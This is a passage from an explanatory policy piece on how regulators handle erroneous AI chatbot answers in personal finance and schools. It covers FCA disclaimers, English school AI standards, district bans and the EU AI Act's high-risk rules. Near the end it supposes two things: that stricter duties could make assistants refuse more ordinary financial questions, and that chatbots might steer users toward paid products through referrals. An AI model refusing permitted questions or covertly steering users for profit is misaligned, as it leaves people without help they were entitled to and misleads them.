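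On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data and information officer, called on AI companies to add clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their financial information. The FCA is also building six of Mills's recommendations into existing work and plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Rusu's request does not legally bind companies outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter.

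The effect of a disclaimer would depend heavily on its wording. A warning that AI can make mistakes would probably do little, since most young investors already know this and a warning icon alone did not reduce trust in a false health claim. The warning "If this answer is wrong, no official scheme will compensate you" might lead some users to check, because many don't know this. The FCA could test both versions on people about to make a real decision.

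### Schools

In education, responsibility is spread more widely. Responsibility for a tutoring bot's false statement may lie with the model's developer, the company that built the product, the teacher who wrote its instructions or the school that chose it. Pupils given a misleading explanation have no equivalent of the Financial Ombudsman, and the harm would be hard to value in money.

In England, the Department for Education publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools and colleges. Under these standards, suppliers should test products with a realistic range of users and uses, test new versions before release, and provide a formal complaints procedure. The standards also cover harmful content, privacy, security and the risk that pupils rely on the tools for too much of their thinking. They don't set a maximum rate of factual errors, so a school still has to ask the supplier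 for its test results in each subject. Those results should include the number of different questions used and the percentage the tool answered correctly.

The two largest American school districts have gone further. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). A ban prevents both the wrong answers and the useful explanations that school-provided tools would have given. It can't stop a 13-year-old from opening ChatGPT at home, where no teacher will see the answer. Which effect is larger depends on how many students do that, and the two districts could now measure this, for instance by comparing homework errors before and after the change.

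The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their purpose. In education, these are systems intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. For these educational uses, they now start on 2 December 2027.

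Most of the tools in this reference would fall outside these duties even then. An automatic exam marker is high-risk under the Act, but a chatbot that explains regression to a student is not, however often it makes mistakes. A tutoring program that grades each answer and uses the grades to choose the next lesson is probably high-risk too, because the Act includes evaluations that steer learning. A school that turns a general chatbot into an exam marker could take on the duties of a provider itself, which few teachers are likely to know.

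The same is true in finance. The Act's high-risk list includes systems used to assess whether people can repay a loan, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not a chatbot that explains savings accounts or tax allowances. The Act therefore addresses decisions that institutions make about people, although most of the harm from hallucinated answers comes from people using them to make their own decisions.

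### Would stricter duties help?

The main argument for stricter duties on general chatbots is that developers can prevent errors more easily than users can. A developer can correct a wrong ISA limit once for millions of users, while each user would have to look it up separately. Yet the user, not the developer, pays the tax bill if the answer is wrong. Companies lose customers when their products are unreliable, but a saver who never discovers the mistake won't switch. Mills adds that chatbots may come to earn money from referrals and paid placement. A company would then profit from steering people towards particular products without the duties of a regulated firm that does the same.

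The case against is that rules can drive people to something worse. Regulated firms told Mills that they can't offer the kind of personal support that unregulated chatbots give freely. They have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable. Suppose a bank's assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and a new duty cuts this to 1% by making it refuse more questions. Some of its users give up and ask a general chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time. If a share s of users leave, the duty reduces the total number of wrong answers only when

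(1 − s) × 1% + s × 10% < 2%

which gives s < 1/9, or about 11%. If the general chatbot were wrong only 3% of the time, up to half of the users could leave before the duty backfired. Those who left would also lose their right to complain to the Ombudsman, which the calculation ignores. Nobody seems to have measured how many people actually switch when a bank's assistant turns them away.

This objection is weaker if the duties cover general chatbots as well as banks and advisers, because users would then have fewer unregulated tools to turn to. But if OpenAI had to meet the full standard for regulated advice, it might block questions about pensions in Britain. That would hurt people who can't afford an adviser, many of whom would be better off with a chatbot's broadly sensible advice to save more and diversify than with no advice at all.

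Narrower duties would avoid much of this. Developers could be required to state that no compensation scheme applies, take current tax limits from official sources, accept reports of errors, and notify logged-in users who received a wrong figure. None of these gives a company much reason to refuse a question. Mills also recommends that the FCA help develop a public-interest AI service for financial guidance. If it were accurate and free, people whose questions a bank's assistant refused would have somewhere better to go, and regulators could be stricter with banks with less risk of making things worse.
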